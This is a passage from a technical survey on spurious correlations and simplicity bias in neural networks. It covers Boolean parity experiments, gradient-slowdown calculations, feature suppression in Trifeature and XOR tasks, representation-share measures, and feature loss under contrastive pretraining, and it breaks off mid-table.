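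Other researchers add information that the labels lack. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains several classifiers that agree on the labeled images but disagree on unlabeled images in which the correlation is weaker. A few extra labels then identify the classifier that uses the core feature. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) tested this approach on pairs of digits with vehicles or garments, with a perfect correlation in the labeled images. Accuracy dropped sharply when the mixture of pairs in the unlabeled images did not suit the method, and tuning the method's settings could not restore it. If the correlation is also perfect in the unlabeled images, these methods can do no better than guessing, because no image distinguishes the two features.

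## Boolean features: how correlation strength and few minority examples slow learning

Experiments on paired images suggest that raising the correlation from 95% to 99% can damage a core feature. But these experiments have no exact measure of how hard a garment or a vehicle is to learn, and because the number of images is fixed, a stronger correlation also means fewer minority examples. *Complexity Matters*, by Qiu, Kuang and Goel, avoids both problems by using strings of bits instead of images. A program can generate as many strings as needed, and the experimenter can set the difficulty of each feature and the correlation strength exactly.

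### Parity and staircase features

Each input is a list of bits with values +1 or −1. The core feature is a function of some of these bits and defines the label without error. The spurious feature is a simpler function of other bits, and the remaining bits are irrelevant. The two functions agree on a sampled input with probability λ, which is the correlation strength.

Qiu and colleagues used two types of function. With three bits, they are

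parity = x₁ × x₂ × x₃
staircase = sign of (x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃).

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | Parity | Staircase sum | Staircase |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | +1 | 3 | +1 |
| +1, +1, −1 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| +1, −1, +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1, −1, −1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| −1, +1, +1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| −1, +1, −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1, −1, +1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| −1, −1, −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Any single bit or product of two bits matches the parity in only four of the eight rows, so a network gains no accuracy until it uses all three bits. The first bit matches the staircase in six rows, so a network can start there and add the longer products later. Training time grows exponentially with the number of bits for parities but only polynomially for staircases. Qiu and colleagues consider staircases more like real data, where simple features often help a network learn harder ones.

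Their standard network has one hidden layer of 100 units and trains by SGD on new examples at every step. Typical experiments pair a 4-bit spurious parity with a 10-bit core parity, or a 7-bit spurious staircase with a 14-bit core staircase. They measure the correlation between the network's predictions and a feature on balanced data, as in the optimizer comparison by Vasudeva and colleagues, which used similar data.

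### Which feature the network learns faster at first

A 2026 analysis by Fazla and Hashemi, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, gives a simple condition for the start of training. The network learns the spurious feature faster when

spurious strength × (2λ − 1) > core strength.

Strength here means how fast the network's score would change if every example pushed a feature in the same direction. At the start of training, the network gives each class a probability of 1/2 on average, so all examples push equally hard. They all push the core feature in the right direction, but the majority and minority examples push the spurious feature in opposite directions, leaving a net push of λ − (1 − λ) = 2λ − 1.

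If the condition holds, the loss on majority examples initially falls below ln 2 (about 0.69), the loss of a random guess, while the loss on minority examples rises above it. The table shows how much stronger the spurious feature must be than the core feature.

| Correlation strength | Required ratio of strengths |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5.00 |
| 75% | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.25 |
| 95% | 1.11 |
| 99% | 1.02 |

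Increasing the correlation beyond 90% hardly changes which feature the network learns faster at first. A spurious feature that is 25% stronger than the core feature already has the advantage.

The proof assumes a very wide network that behaves almost like a linear model, with separate parts for the two features. It also assumes that each feature is equally strong in every example. A second version drops the equal-strength assumption, so the outcome for a minority example also depends on how strong its own features are. The model's prediction may improve from the start for a waterbird in front of a faint forest, while it gets worse for one in front of a vivid forest.

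Fazla and Hashemi checked the condition on a linear model with two inputs and report that the behavior of the minority examples changed where they expected. The check isn't exact, because they used "strength" to mean the size of an input, and a linear model's learning speed depends on the square of that size. At a correlation of 75%, the spurious input would need to be only 1.41 times as large as the core input, rather than twice. They also tracked a ResNet-50 on landbirds with land backgrounds from Waterbirds. Its scores for the backgrounds alone settled much earlier than its scores for the birds alone, which fits the theory but does not test the inequality.

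The parity analysis in *Complexity Matters* leads to the same inequality, with strengths that depend on the number of bits. For long inputs of length n, each extra bit in a parity reduces its initial gradient by a factor of roughly √n. A 4-bit parity therefore starts with a much larger gradient than a 10-bit one unless λ is close to 50%.

### How much the core gradient shrinks

Learning the spurious feature first does harm mainly because the network then learns the core feature more slowly. Qiu and colleagues calculated the size of this slowdown.

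Suppose that the network has made the best possible use of the spurious bits and has not yet learned anything about the core feature. The spurious feature matches the label with probability λ, so the network should give that probability to the class it indicates. The corresponding score is

score = ln(λ / (1 − λ)) × spurious feature.

With the usual classification loss, an example's gradient is proportional to its error, which is 1 minus the probability the network gives to the correct label. The error is 1 − λ on majority examples and λ on minority examples. Weighted by the size of the groups, the average is

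λ × (1 − λ) + (1 − λ) × λ = 2λ(1 − λ).

Without a spurious correlation, the network would start with an error of 1/2 on every example. The core gradient is therefore multiplied by

2λ(1 − λ) / (1/2) = 4λ(1 − λ).

The two terms in the average are now equal, so the majority and minority groups influence the weights equally. The remaining gradient is a smaller version of the one a balanced dataset would give. It still points toward the core feature, so training can eventually succeed.

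| Correlation strength | Majority error | Minority error | Average error | Core gradient | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.00 | none |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.320 | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.04 | 25 times |
| 100% | 0 | no examples | 0 | 0 | never learned |

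As the correlation rises from 95% to 99%, the core gradient falls by a factor of almost five, although the first condition hardly changes. The zero in the last row is consistent with the failure to learn cars and trucks in paired images when the correlation is perfect.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The network consists of one part that has already learned the spurious feature and another part whose output is still close to zero.
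- The two features use separate bits, and each takes both of its values equally often.
- The data is unlimited, so the gradient is an average over all possible inputs.
- The result describes the moment when core learning begins.

The slowdown eases as the network becomes confident about the core feature. At 95%, the gradient toward that feature starts at 0.19 of its normal size and approaches 0.44. Images also break the second assumption, because a network may use the same edge detectors for birds and backgrounds.

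### Measured learning times

Qiu and colleagues counted the epochs (here, rounds of 10,000 new examples) until the core correlation reached 0.95, equivalent to 97.5% accuracy. Learning time changed little up to a correlation strength of about 80% and then rose sharply. For parities, the sharpest slowdown came above 90%. Even at 99%, the network eventually learned the core function perfectly.

They call 80% a threshold and suggest two causes. The spurious gradient may exceed the core gradient only above a certain correlation, and spurious units may become harder to unlearn. But the formula above predicts much of the pattern without a threshold. The expected learning time rises by a factor of 1.6 as the correlation increases from 50% to 80%, and by a factor of 16 from 80% to 99%.

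Simpler spurious features delayed learning of the core feature more, probably because the network learns them sooner, so the gradient for the core feature is small for more of the training. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature caused a clear delay.

With parities, the network learns the spurious function in a sudden early jump, while with staircases it learns parts of both functions at the same time. This matters for methods such as Just Train Twice, which treat a network's early mistakes as minority examples. On the harder staircase data, the overlap between these mistakes and the true minority group (the number of examples in both divided by the number in either) never reached 0.5.

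### A proof for two core bits

These results combine experiments with calculations for single moments in training. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar analyze the whole training process when the core feature is whether two bits differ and the spurious feature is a single bit.

Early on, the weights for both features grow by a similar percentage at each step, but the spurious weights also get a much larger constant increase. Once the network classifies the majority examples confidently, the growth of the core weights falls exponentially with that confidence. If the minority share shrinks fast enough as the inputs get longer, accuracy on minority examples approaches zero over the training period the proof covers.

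For a fixed minority share, LaBonte and Muthukumar give only simulations and a simplified model of one hidden unit. In the simulations, the spurious weights first grow and then shrink if the minority share is large enough, and several units pick up the core feature. In the simplified model, the core weight grows at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) × ln(λ / (1 − λ)).

In this formula, λ is the correlation strength, as above, whereas in the paper it is the minority share. The first factor is the average error from the earlier calculation. The second appears because the same unit handles both features, and a stronger correlation gives it a larger output weight, which speeds up everything the unit learns. If the core weight starts at 0.01, it overtakes the spurious weight after 12.6 units of time at a correlation of 90%, 18.4 at 95% and 59 at 99%. Learning at 99% therefore takes about five times as long as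 at 90%, compared with nine times under the formula for separate units, so the slowdown depends on how the network divides the features among its units.

### Separate core and spurious units

Late in training, some hidden units in the Boolean networks have large weights on the spurious bits and others on the core bits. The core units are the ones that did not respond strongly to the spurious bits early in training. Qiu and colleagues found the same split in a four-layer network, where core units received their input mainly from core units in the layer below.

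This split explains how last-layer retraining can work so well. The table shows the average size of the last-layer weights attached to each type of unit.

| Last layer | Parity: core, spurious | Staircase: core, spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.53, 0.97 | 1.38, 0.77 |
| Refitted on biased data | 0.57, 0.16 | 0.17, 0.08 |
| Refitted on balanced data | 0.57, 0.01 | 0.17, 0.01 |

Refitting on balanced data nearly disconnects the spurious units. Refitting on the biased data also reduces their relative weight, but much less.

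The evidence for a similar split in image networks is weaker. Qiu and colleagues fitted one new last layer to the core feature and another to the spurious feature, then counted the units with large weights in each. On Waterbirds, they found 135 core units and 72 spurious units, with 6 in both sets. On CelebA, they found 149 core units and 134 spurious units, with 12 in both. They interpret the small overlap as evidence of separate subnetworks, but it is close to what chance would produce. Random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the units with large weights before retraining, would share about 6 units on Waterbirds and 14 on CelebA.

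The split can also hinder learning of the core feature. Qiu and colleagues prove that a unit with sufficiently large weights on the spurious bits receives no gradient toward the core bits, assuming the rest of the network already responds equally strongly to the core feature on all inputs. Roughly, this is because the core bits are too weak to change whether the unit is active. Such a unit is no longer available for the core feature, and they warn that a small network might never learn that feature, though they deduce this from the proof and not from an experiment.

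### What happens to the spurious feature afterwards

At high correlation strengths, the spurious feature remained easy to decode after the network had learned the core feature, even with a weight penalty. At a correlation strength of about 60%, the network gradually lost the spurious feature.

The loss function explains part of this. If c is the core feature's contribution to the score for the correct class and s is the size of the spurious feature's contribution, the average loss is

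loss = −λ × ln φ(c + s) − (1 − λ) × ln φ(c − s),

where φ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns a score into a probability. At a correlation of 95%, the best value of s is 2.94 when c is 0 and about 1.58 when c is 3. Qiu and colleagues write that s would reach zero if c could grow without limit. But for any fixed c, the value of s that minimizes this loss stays above half its initial value, or 1.47 in this example. The loss therefore gives the network a reason to keep using the spurious feature however well it knows the core feature. On balanced data the best value of s is zero, in line with the small spurious weights after balanced retraining.

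Barsbey and colleagues argue that spurious units are not always stable. In a ResNet-18 trained on colored digits with a high learning rate, units that responded mainly to the digit tended to keep doing so, unlike units that responded mainly to color. In a smaller network, large updates repeatedly reduced a unit's reliance on color, probably because of errors on minority examples. The Boolean experiments used a low learning rate of 0.0001, which may have made the spurious units look more permanent than they need to be.

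Balanced training data does not always remove a spurious feature either. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) trained small language networks on artificial data at several correlation strengths. Some features remained easy to extract even at 50%, where they did not predict the label on their own. These features help predict the label only in combination with other information, as word overlap between two sentences does. The spurious bits in the Boolean data have no such use.

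### When the supply of minority examples runs out

So far, the network has received new examples at every step. Minority examples are rare at a correlation of 99%, but longer training eventually supplies enough of them. A fixed dataset of 40,000 examples contains only 400, and longer training just repeats the same ones.

Qiu and colleagues also trained on fixed datasets of 20,000 to 60,000 examples. With parities, a strong spurious correlation clearly reduced the final core correlation, which was low in many runs and depended heavily on the random starting weights. Staircases gave more consistent results, but a stronger spurious correlation again lowered the final core correlation. Slow learning and scarce data probably make each other worse. While the core gradient is small, the network has time to memorize the few minority examples, and after that almost no error remains to drive further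 learning.

Two harder tests show that this can damage the representation itself. One uses 60,000 staircase examples with a 10-bit spurious feature, a 14-bit core feature and a correlation of 90%. The other pairs images of cats or dogs (the core feature) with images of cars or trucks (the spurious feature) at a correlation of 95%. The table gives the reported correlations converted to average accuracy over the groups.

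| Training and last layer | Staircase | Cats or dogs |
|---|---|---|
| No spurious correlation | 88.0% | 85.0% |
| Spurious correlation, original last layer | 78.0% | 68.8% |
| Spurious correlation, retrained last layer | 81.0% | 77.5% |

Retraining recovers 3 of the 10 points lost on the staircase and about 9 of the 16 lost on the animals. Both networks remain at least 7 points below networks trained without the correlation, so underweighting explains only part of the loss. The staircase data contained about 6,000 minority examples, far more than Waterbirds has, but they were too few to learn such a complex function. Debiasing methods that rely on an early-stopped network did worse than ordinary training in both tests.

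In these fixed datasets, the correlation and the number of minority examples always change together. Other experiments come closer to separating them.

### Removing minority examples or majority examples

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) compared the effect of removing minority examples with that of removing the same number of examples at random. They fine-tuned language models on MultiNLI and treated word overlap as the spurious feature. When every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the second usually follows from the first. Only 727 of about 393,000 training pairs have complete overlap but a different label.

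They tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs with high overlap, where guessing gives 50%.

| Model | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, random weights | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-Base, pretrained | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-Large, pretrained | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-Large, pretrained | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Tu and colleagues then removed pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first, starting with those that had the highest overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models did little better than guessing on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples had no such effect. The loss of accuracy therefore came from the missing counterexamples rather than the smaller dataset, although removing the counterexamples also strengthened the correlation.

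The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on how hard the core feature is to learn. In a second task, models judged whether two questions had the same meaning, and the spurious feature was whether they contained the same words. The training data had 247 counterexamples with exactly the same words but different meanings. On a test set of such pairs, accuracies were between 36% and 43%, and pretraining gave little or no benefit. To compare the two tasks, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on 11,990 examples from each test. The models quickly reached 100% on HANS but only about 90% on the question pairs, even with all the examples.

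Minority examples also took longer to learn. During fine-tuning of BERT-Base on MultiNLI, average accuracy on new examples stopped improving after about 5 epochs, but minority accuracy kept improving until about epoch 10. Stopping when average accuracy levels off can therefore end training too early for the minority groups. These are all measurements of predictions, so they do not show whether the core feature or its weight in the last layer was still improving.

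In contrast, Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups by keeping every example in the smallest group and removing examples from the others, which weakens the correlation. Large networks did better on minority groups with this balancing than with reweighting, so a strong correlation is harmful even when the smallest group stays the same size. These results, too, are measurements of predictions.

Rolf and colleagues varied group size and total dataset size on a grid in *Representation Matters* (2021). They fitted their results with a formula of the form

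loss in group g = A × (size of group g)^(−p) + B × (total size)^(−q) + constant,

where A, B, p and q are positive and can differ between groups. The first term is the benefit of more examples from the group itself, and the second is the benefit of more data from any group. They adjusted the number of epochs so that networks trained on large and small datasets took nearly the same number of steps, which keeps training time from distorting the comparison. The formula describes data from groups in general, however, and has no term for a misleading correlation. In the Boolean data, adding majority examples can slow the learning of the core feature, while in this formula more data always helps.

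More examples from a group do not always improve performance on that group. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) varied each group's share of the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100% and found that some groups, such as those defined by gender in the hospital dataset MIMIC, did not benefit from a larger share. The formula from 2021 could not be fitted reliably to these results. In part of the study, only the last layer was fine-tuned, so extra examples could not improve the representation.

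*Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) instead varied the amount of training data in which the experimenters had broken the link between the spurious feature and the label, and found that more of this data made networks more robust. In tasks where the core feature could not fully predict the label, larger networks relied more on the spurious feature, so larger networks are not always safer, despite the warning about small Boolean networks.

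## Shapes, colours and textures: easy features that suppress harder ones

In the Boolean experiments, a strong spurious feature slowed or prevented the learning of the core feature. Training can also damage a feature that could be decoded before training began. An image network's activations contain information about the colors and shapes in its input even when its weights are random. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) decoded several features before and after training and found that networks sometimes lose part of a feature that predicts the label perfectly.

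### Trifeature images

The Trifeature dataset contains 100,000 computer-generated images. Each shows one object with one of ten shapes, one of ten colours and one of ten textures (fine surface patterns). The object's position and rotation vary at random. Any of the three features can define the label, and the experimenter can correlate that feature with either of the others to any degree.

Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and ResNet-50, both from random weights, on images with seven shapes, seven colours and seven textures. They then fitted linear decoders to images in which the three features were unrelated. Guessing a feature's value would give 14.3% accuracy.

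Before training, color was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Color was perfectly decodable from ResNet-50 and from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. This order is plausible because a single pixel reveals the color, while recognizing a shape requires many pixels.

When one feature defined the label and the other two were unrelated to it, training made the label feature easier to decode, unless its decoding accuracy was already at the maximum. The other two became harder to decode than in the untrained network, though their accuracy stayed above chance.

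### Two features that both predict the label

A feature that predicts the label perfectly is also unnecessary if another feature predicts it equally well. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly.

| Perfect predictors | Easier to decode after training | Where the other feature fell below its untrained level |
|---|---|---|
| Color and shape | Color | Shape: AlexNet's last convolutional and first fully connected layers; ResNet-50's final representation |
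| Shape and texture | Shape | Texture: AlexNet's last convolutional layer |

Shape dominates texture, but colour dominates shape, so whether a feature dominates depends on the feature it is paired with as well as on its own difficulty. In both pairs and both architectures, the dominant feature was easier to decode before training. Decoding features from an untrained network could therefore predict with little compute which one will dominate, although the evidence covers only two pairs.

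The loss of shape in ResNet-50 is the most relevant result for last-layer retraining because it occurs in the last layer's input. In AlexNet, the reported losses are in earlier layers.

The outcome was different when only one feature was perfectly reliable. Hermann and Lampinen made a second feature agree with the label feature in 10% to 90% of images, where 10% means no correlation. Training always made the label feature easier to decode. The second feature's decodability generally stayed at its untrained level or fell below it, and the drop was about the same at most correlation strengths. At 90%, it rose slightly above the untrained level. With 4,900 training images, a 90% correlation leaves about 490 counterexamples, evidently enough for the networks to learn the right feature. This agrees with the results on paired images, where the core feature remained highly decodable at 95% and the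 worst losses came at 100%.

### A 90% feature that loses to an 80% feature

In those image experiments, the core feature was always perfectly reliable. Hermann and Lampinen used a second, non-visual task to test what happens when neither feature is perfectly reliable. Each input is a list of 32 bits. The first 16 contain an easy feature, which a weighted sum can extract. The other 16 contain a hard feature, the XOR of two bits (whether they differ), which a network needs a hidden layer to compute.

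The hard feature matched the label in 90% of examples. The researchers varied the easy feature's reliability from 50% to 100% and trained a five-layer fully connected network on 256 examples. To see which feature the network used, they tested it on data where only one of the two predicted the label.

The network relied on the hard feature when the easy one was only weakly predictive. By the time the easy feature predicted the label correctly 80% of the time, the network relied more on that feature, although the hard one was still more reliable. Because the two features' errors are independent, the most accurate rule is to follow the hard feature whenever they disagree. That rule would be right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for following the easy feature.

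Memorization does not explain this choice. Among 256 examples, the hard feature is wrong in about 26 and the easy one in about 51, so relying on the hard feature would leave fewer exceptions to memorize. The sample is also large enough to detect the hard feature statistically. The XOR of an unrelated pair of bits would match the label in about 50% of the examples, give or take 3 points, while the hard feature matches it in 90%.

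The order of learning offers a better explanation. When the easy feature was 65% reliable, a decoder could read it from the untrained network with about 75% accuracy, but could read the hard feature only at chance. The network learned the easy feature first, then relied on it less as it learned the hard one, although its answers still matched the hard feature less than 80% of the time. So the same network and the same amount of data can produce a usable XOR feature when competition from the easy feature is weak.

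### Why reweighting cannot recover the hard feature

A new last layer could correct most of the errors on Waterbirds, but it could not have done so in the XOR task. There, linear decoders could reliably read the hard feature only when the network was also using it, so when the easy feature dominated, a new last layer would have had little to reweight.

Hermann and Lampinen repeated the test with nonlinear decoders that had a hidden layer of 64 units, and fitted them to 2,048 examples, eight times as many as the network had seen. These decoders did slightly better than linear ones fitted to the same data, but their accuracy still dropped sharply as the easy feature became more reliable.

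Linear decoders could still recover single input bits with about 80% accuracy, even those from the half whose feature did not help predict the label. If the decoding errors for two bits were independent, combining the decoded bits would give the correct XOR in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. So some information about the hard feature may survive, but in a much poorer form than the feature itself.

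"Suppression" covers two different outcomes in these experiments. In the image experiments, shape became harder to decode after training than before. In the XOR task, the hard feature started at chance and the network failed to learn it, so by the criteria set out earlier it is close to absent rather than suppressed. Both cases differ from underweighting because the representation itself is worse.

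In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) distinguished hidden features from damaged ones in a small network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and reconstructs them. They trained the network to stop outputting one feature and measured the AUC for detecting it, where 0.5 is chance. The table shows averages over 30 networks in which that feature shares an axis with another.

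| Part of the network that training could change | AUC after restoring the output's original bias |
|---|---|
| Output layer only | 0.820 |
| Output layer and compression, at equal learning rates | 0.501 |

With the compression fixed, the feature's output had an AUC of 0.504, but restoring the bias alone recovered most of the detection. When the compression could change too, the AUC of a linear decoder on the four numbers also fell, from 0.867 to 0.511, though more flexible decoders still found traces of the feature.

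Samanta and colleagues also found that training only the other 15 outputs could weaken the feature, even with no penalty on its own output. Evidently, a feature that shares limited space with others can weaken because the network improves its use of the others. The experiment squeezes 16 features into four numbers, which makes competition between them unusually severe, and it has no spurious correlation. It therefore illustrates a possible mechanism but does not show that image networks lose shape features in the same way.

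### Small datasets, random weights and artificial features

One could object that these failures come from toy data, small networks and random starting weights. The evidence differs for each of these factors.

The size of the dataset probably matters a good deal. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to find the shortest description of the labels:

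total length = bits to describe the rule + bits to correct its errors.

A complex rule is worth learning only if it saves more bits on the labels than it takes to describe. In the XOR task, encoding a label takes about 0.72 bits given the easy feature at 80% and 0.47 bits given the hard feature at 90%. The hard feature thus saves about 65 bits more than the easy one over 256 examples and 650 bits more over 2,560. If the hard feature took 200 more bits to describe, the easy feature would give the shorter total description with the smaller dataset, and the hard feature would with the larger one. Marty and colleagues found that the features neural networks selected on a partly artificial benchmark changed with the amount of data as this account predicts. More data can also make an unreliable complex cue worth learning, so it does not always help.

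Pretraining weakens the case for outright loss, but not the preference for easy features. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, rewarded the language model GPT-2 for writing positive text when a prompt contained a core feature and negative text otherwise. In one task, the core feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating. They measured how easily a decoder could learn each feature before fine-tuning, using the code length described earlier, and computed

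relative extractability = code length of spurious feature / code length of core feature.

When the two features always occurred together in training, a higher ratio went with higher rewards on test prompts that contained only one of them. Harder core features also required more counterexamples. High rewards on prompts with only the spurious feature required counterexamples in 1% of the training data for one task, 5% for the rating task and 50% for a task that involved counting spaces. Cruz and colleagues report that Lovering and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary supervised fine-tuning in 2021. Decodability before training therefore also predicts which features pretrained models use, but neither result shows that fine-tuning damages the features they don't use.

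Decoding results from small transformers suggest that fine-tuning on a spurious correlation often leaves pretrained abilities intact. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) fine-tuned models on data with such a correlation, then tried to decode a count that the models had learned to compute in pretraining. In most cases, the count could be decoded about as well as before. Fine-tuning had mainly added a small transformation on top of the old ability. Pretraining does not protect completely, though, as the label-noise experiments of Ye and colleagues showed.

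The artificial features are the least convincing part of the objection when it comes to predictions. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. For a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero), they derive the condition under which the spurious feature has more influence:

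spurious scale × spurious separation > core scale × core separation.

Scale is the size of a feature in the input, and separation is the distance from a class average to the midpoint between the classes, in standard deviations. A core feature that is right 90% of the time has a separation of 1.28, and a spurious feature that is right 85% of the time has a separation of 1.04. The network favours this spurious feature if its scale is more than about 24% larger. A linear network does not favour the larger feature in this way. The derivation uses several approximations, and the condition predicts only which feature the network favours, not how strongly.

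Hermann and colleagues found the same preference in a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds. Its accuracy on birds with misleading backgrounds fell further than the background's reliability could justify. Accuracy improved when they enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or removed its colour. They also saw the effect in networks pretrained on ImageNet. But these experiments measured which features the networks used, and the networks could have represented the birds well in all these cases.

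Evidence from ordinary photographs suggests that a network can learn complex features without relying on them much. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) extracted 10,000 features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and rated each as more complex if linear decoders could read it only in late layers. Simple features included sky and grass, and complex ones included whiskers and insect legs. Complex features tended to appear later in training and contributed less to the final scores. This method cannot reveal features that the network failed to learn.

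The order of the features also varies with the data. Shape beat texture in Trifeature, but researchers still dispute whether it does in photographs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information from images at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they shuffled small patches, which destroys local shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected that the two alterations do different amounts of damage. When they compared blurred and distorted images with similar estimated losses of information about the category, all five convolutional networks they tested depended more on texture. Both studies measure reliance, so they do not establish which feature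 is easier to decode.

The preference for easy features thus extends well beyond toy data. The evidence that training makes a harder feature less readable is narrower, and the clearest examples still come from small networks trained from scratch.

### Unequal shares for features learned equally well

Easy features dominate representations even when features don't compete to predict the same label. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several unrelated features, each with its own output, so that all were equally necessary. In the basic experiment, the easy feature was the value of one bit and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The network learned both perfectly, including on new examples.

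They then measured the share of the representation that each feature explains:

share = 1 − (variance left after predicting the activations from the feature) / (total variance).

In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

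Learning order accounts for part of the gap between the easy and hard features. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still had the larger share. Another part arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several equivalent ways that a linear analysis treats as different. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its input bits, the gap disappeared. A feature present in 10% of examples also received a smaller share than an equally difficult one present in 50%.

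The bias has exceptions. Fully trained networks slightly favored the hard feature when trained with moderate dropout and the Adam optimizer. On images of single objects, color occupied the largest share of the representation in convolutional networks without residual connections (links that let activations skip layers). In ResNets, shape occupied the largest share, even though they learned color first and shape last. The order in which a network learns features therefore does not reliably predict how much of the representation each will occupy.

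### Measuring quality by variance or similarity

The hard feature in this experiment accounted for about 5% of the representation's variance but supported perfect accuracy, so a small share of variance does not mean that a feature is poor. Lampinen and colleagues could also reverse the network's answer for either feature, without affecting the other, by changing the activations along that feature's direction. The hard feature needed a smaller change, as expected from its smaller scale.

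Methods that keep only the directions of greatest variance can miss such a feature. When Lampinen and colleagues reduced the representation to its top two principal components, they could still decode the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four components. Freeze then Train also relies on principal components, so it runs the same risk.

Comparisons between networks have a similar weakness. Representational similarity analysis measures the distance between every pair of inputs in one network's representation, then correlates these distances with those from another network. Hermann and Lampinen give an example of two small networks that both compute XOR, each with two hidden units.

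| Input bits | Network A: "either bit", "both bits" | Network B: "only the first", "only the second" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Network A gives the two mixed inputs identical representations and places 0, 0 and 1, 1 farthest apart. Network B does the reverse. The two networks give the same answer to every input, yet the correlation between their straight-line distances is about −0.8. In larger networks, Hermann and Lampinen found that a model trained on both the easy and the hard feature looked very similar to one trained with a perfectly predictive easy feature. High similarity to a network known to have a good core feature is therefore weak evidence that a model has one too.

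These differences also affect decoded accuracy, though less strongly. Lampinen and colleagues fitted new classifiers to frozen representations, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied more on the easy feature when both were highly predictive. Group-balanced data reduces this problem but does not always remove it, as the whitening results on Waterbirds showed.

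Ignoring variance altogether would create a different problem, because many low-variance directions contain only noise. Lampinen and colleagues also report similar biases with other similarity measures, including some that depend less directly on variance. Decoding the core feature directly avoids much of this difficulty, but the researcher must know in advance which feature to look for.

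## Contrastive pretraining: features lost without any labels

In the experiments so far, an easy feature crowded out a harder one because it helped predict the label. Contrastive pretraining uses no labels, but a network can still lose features in much the same way. SimCLR, one of the self-supervised methods compared earlier, is the standard example of contrastive pretraining on images, and CLIP applies the same idea to photos and captions.

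### The contrastive loss

SimCLR takes a batch of n images and makes two altered views of each by random cropping and recoloring. For every view, the network must pick out the other view of the same image, its partner, from the remaining 2n − 1 views. The loss for view i is

loss = −ln [ exp(s(i, partner) / τ) / Σ exp(s(i, k) / τ) ],

where the sum covers every view k except i itself. The similarity s is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature τ controls how much the loss concentrates on the most similar views.

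Any feature helps if both views share it and other images lack it, whether or not it has anything to do with the classes in a later task. Suppose that each image carries a random number of b bits that the network can easily read. In a batch of 1,024 images, the average number of other images with the same number is

1,023 / 2^b,

or about 512 for one bit, 32 for five bits, 1 for ten bits and 0.03 for fifteen. The network needs the rest of the picture only to separate images that share a number. With fifteen bits there are almost none, so learning about the objects in the picture hardly reduces the loss. The random number is unrelated to the objects, so this kind of suppression doesn't even require a spurious correlation.

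### Three datasets with an adjustable easy feature

Chen, Luo and Li tested this in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020), using images in which they could control the easy feature. They trained networks with SimCLR, froze them and fitted linear classifiers to the representations.

One dataset consists of pairs of handwritten digits on a blank canvas. The first digit is always 20 pixels wide, and the width of the second varies from 20 to 80. The table shows a linear classifier's percent accuracy at recognizing the first digit.

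| Width of the other digit | Supervised | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 16.5 |
| 40 | 99.2 | 96.2 | 98.3 | 16.6 |
| 50 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 87.5 | 16.6 |
| 60 | 99.1 | 88.5 | 24.9 | 16.6 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 39.9 | 20.3 | 16.5 |

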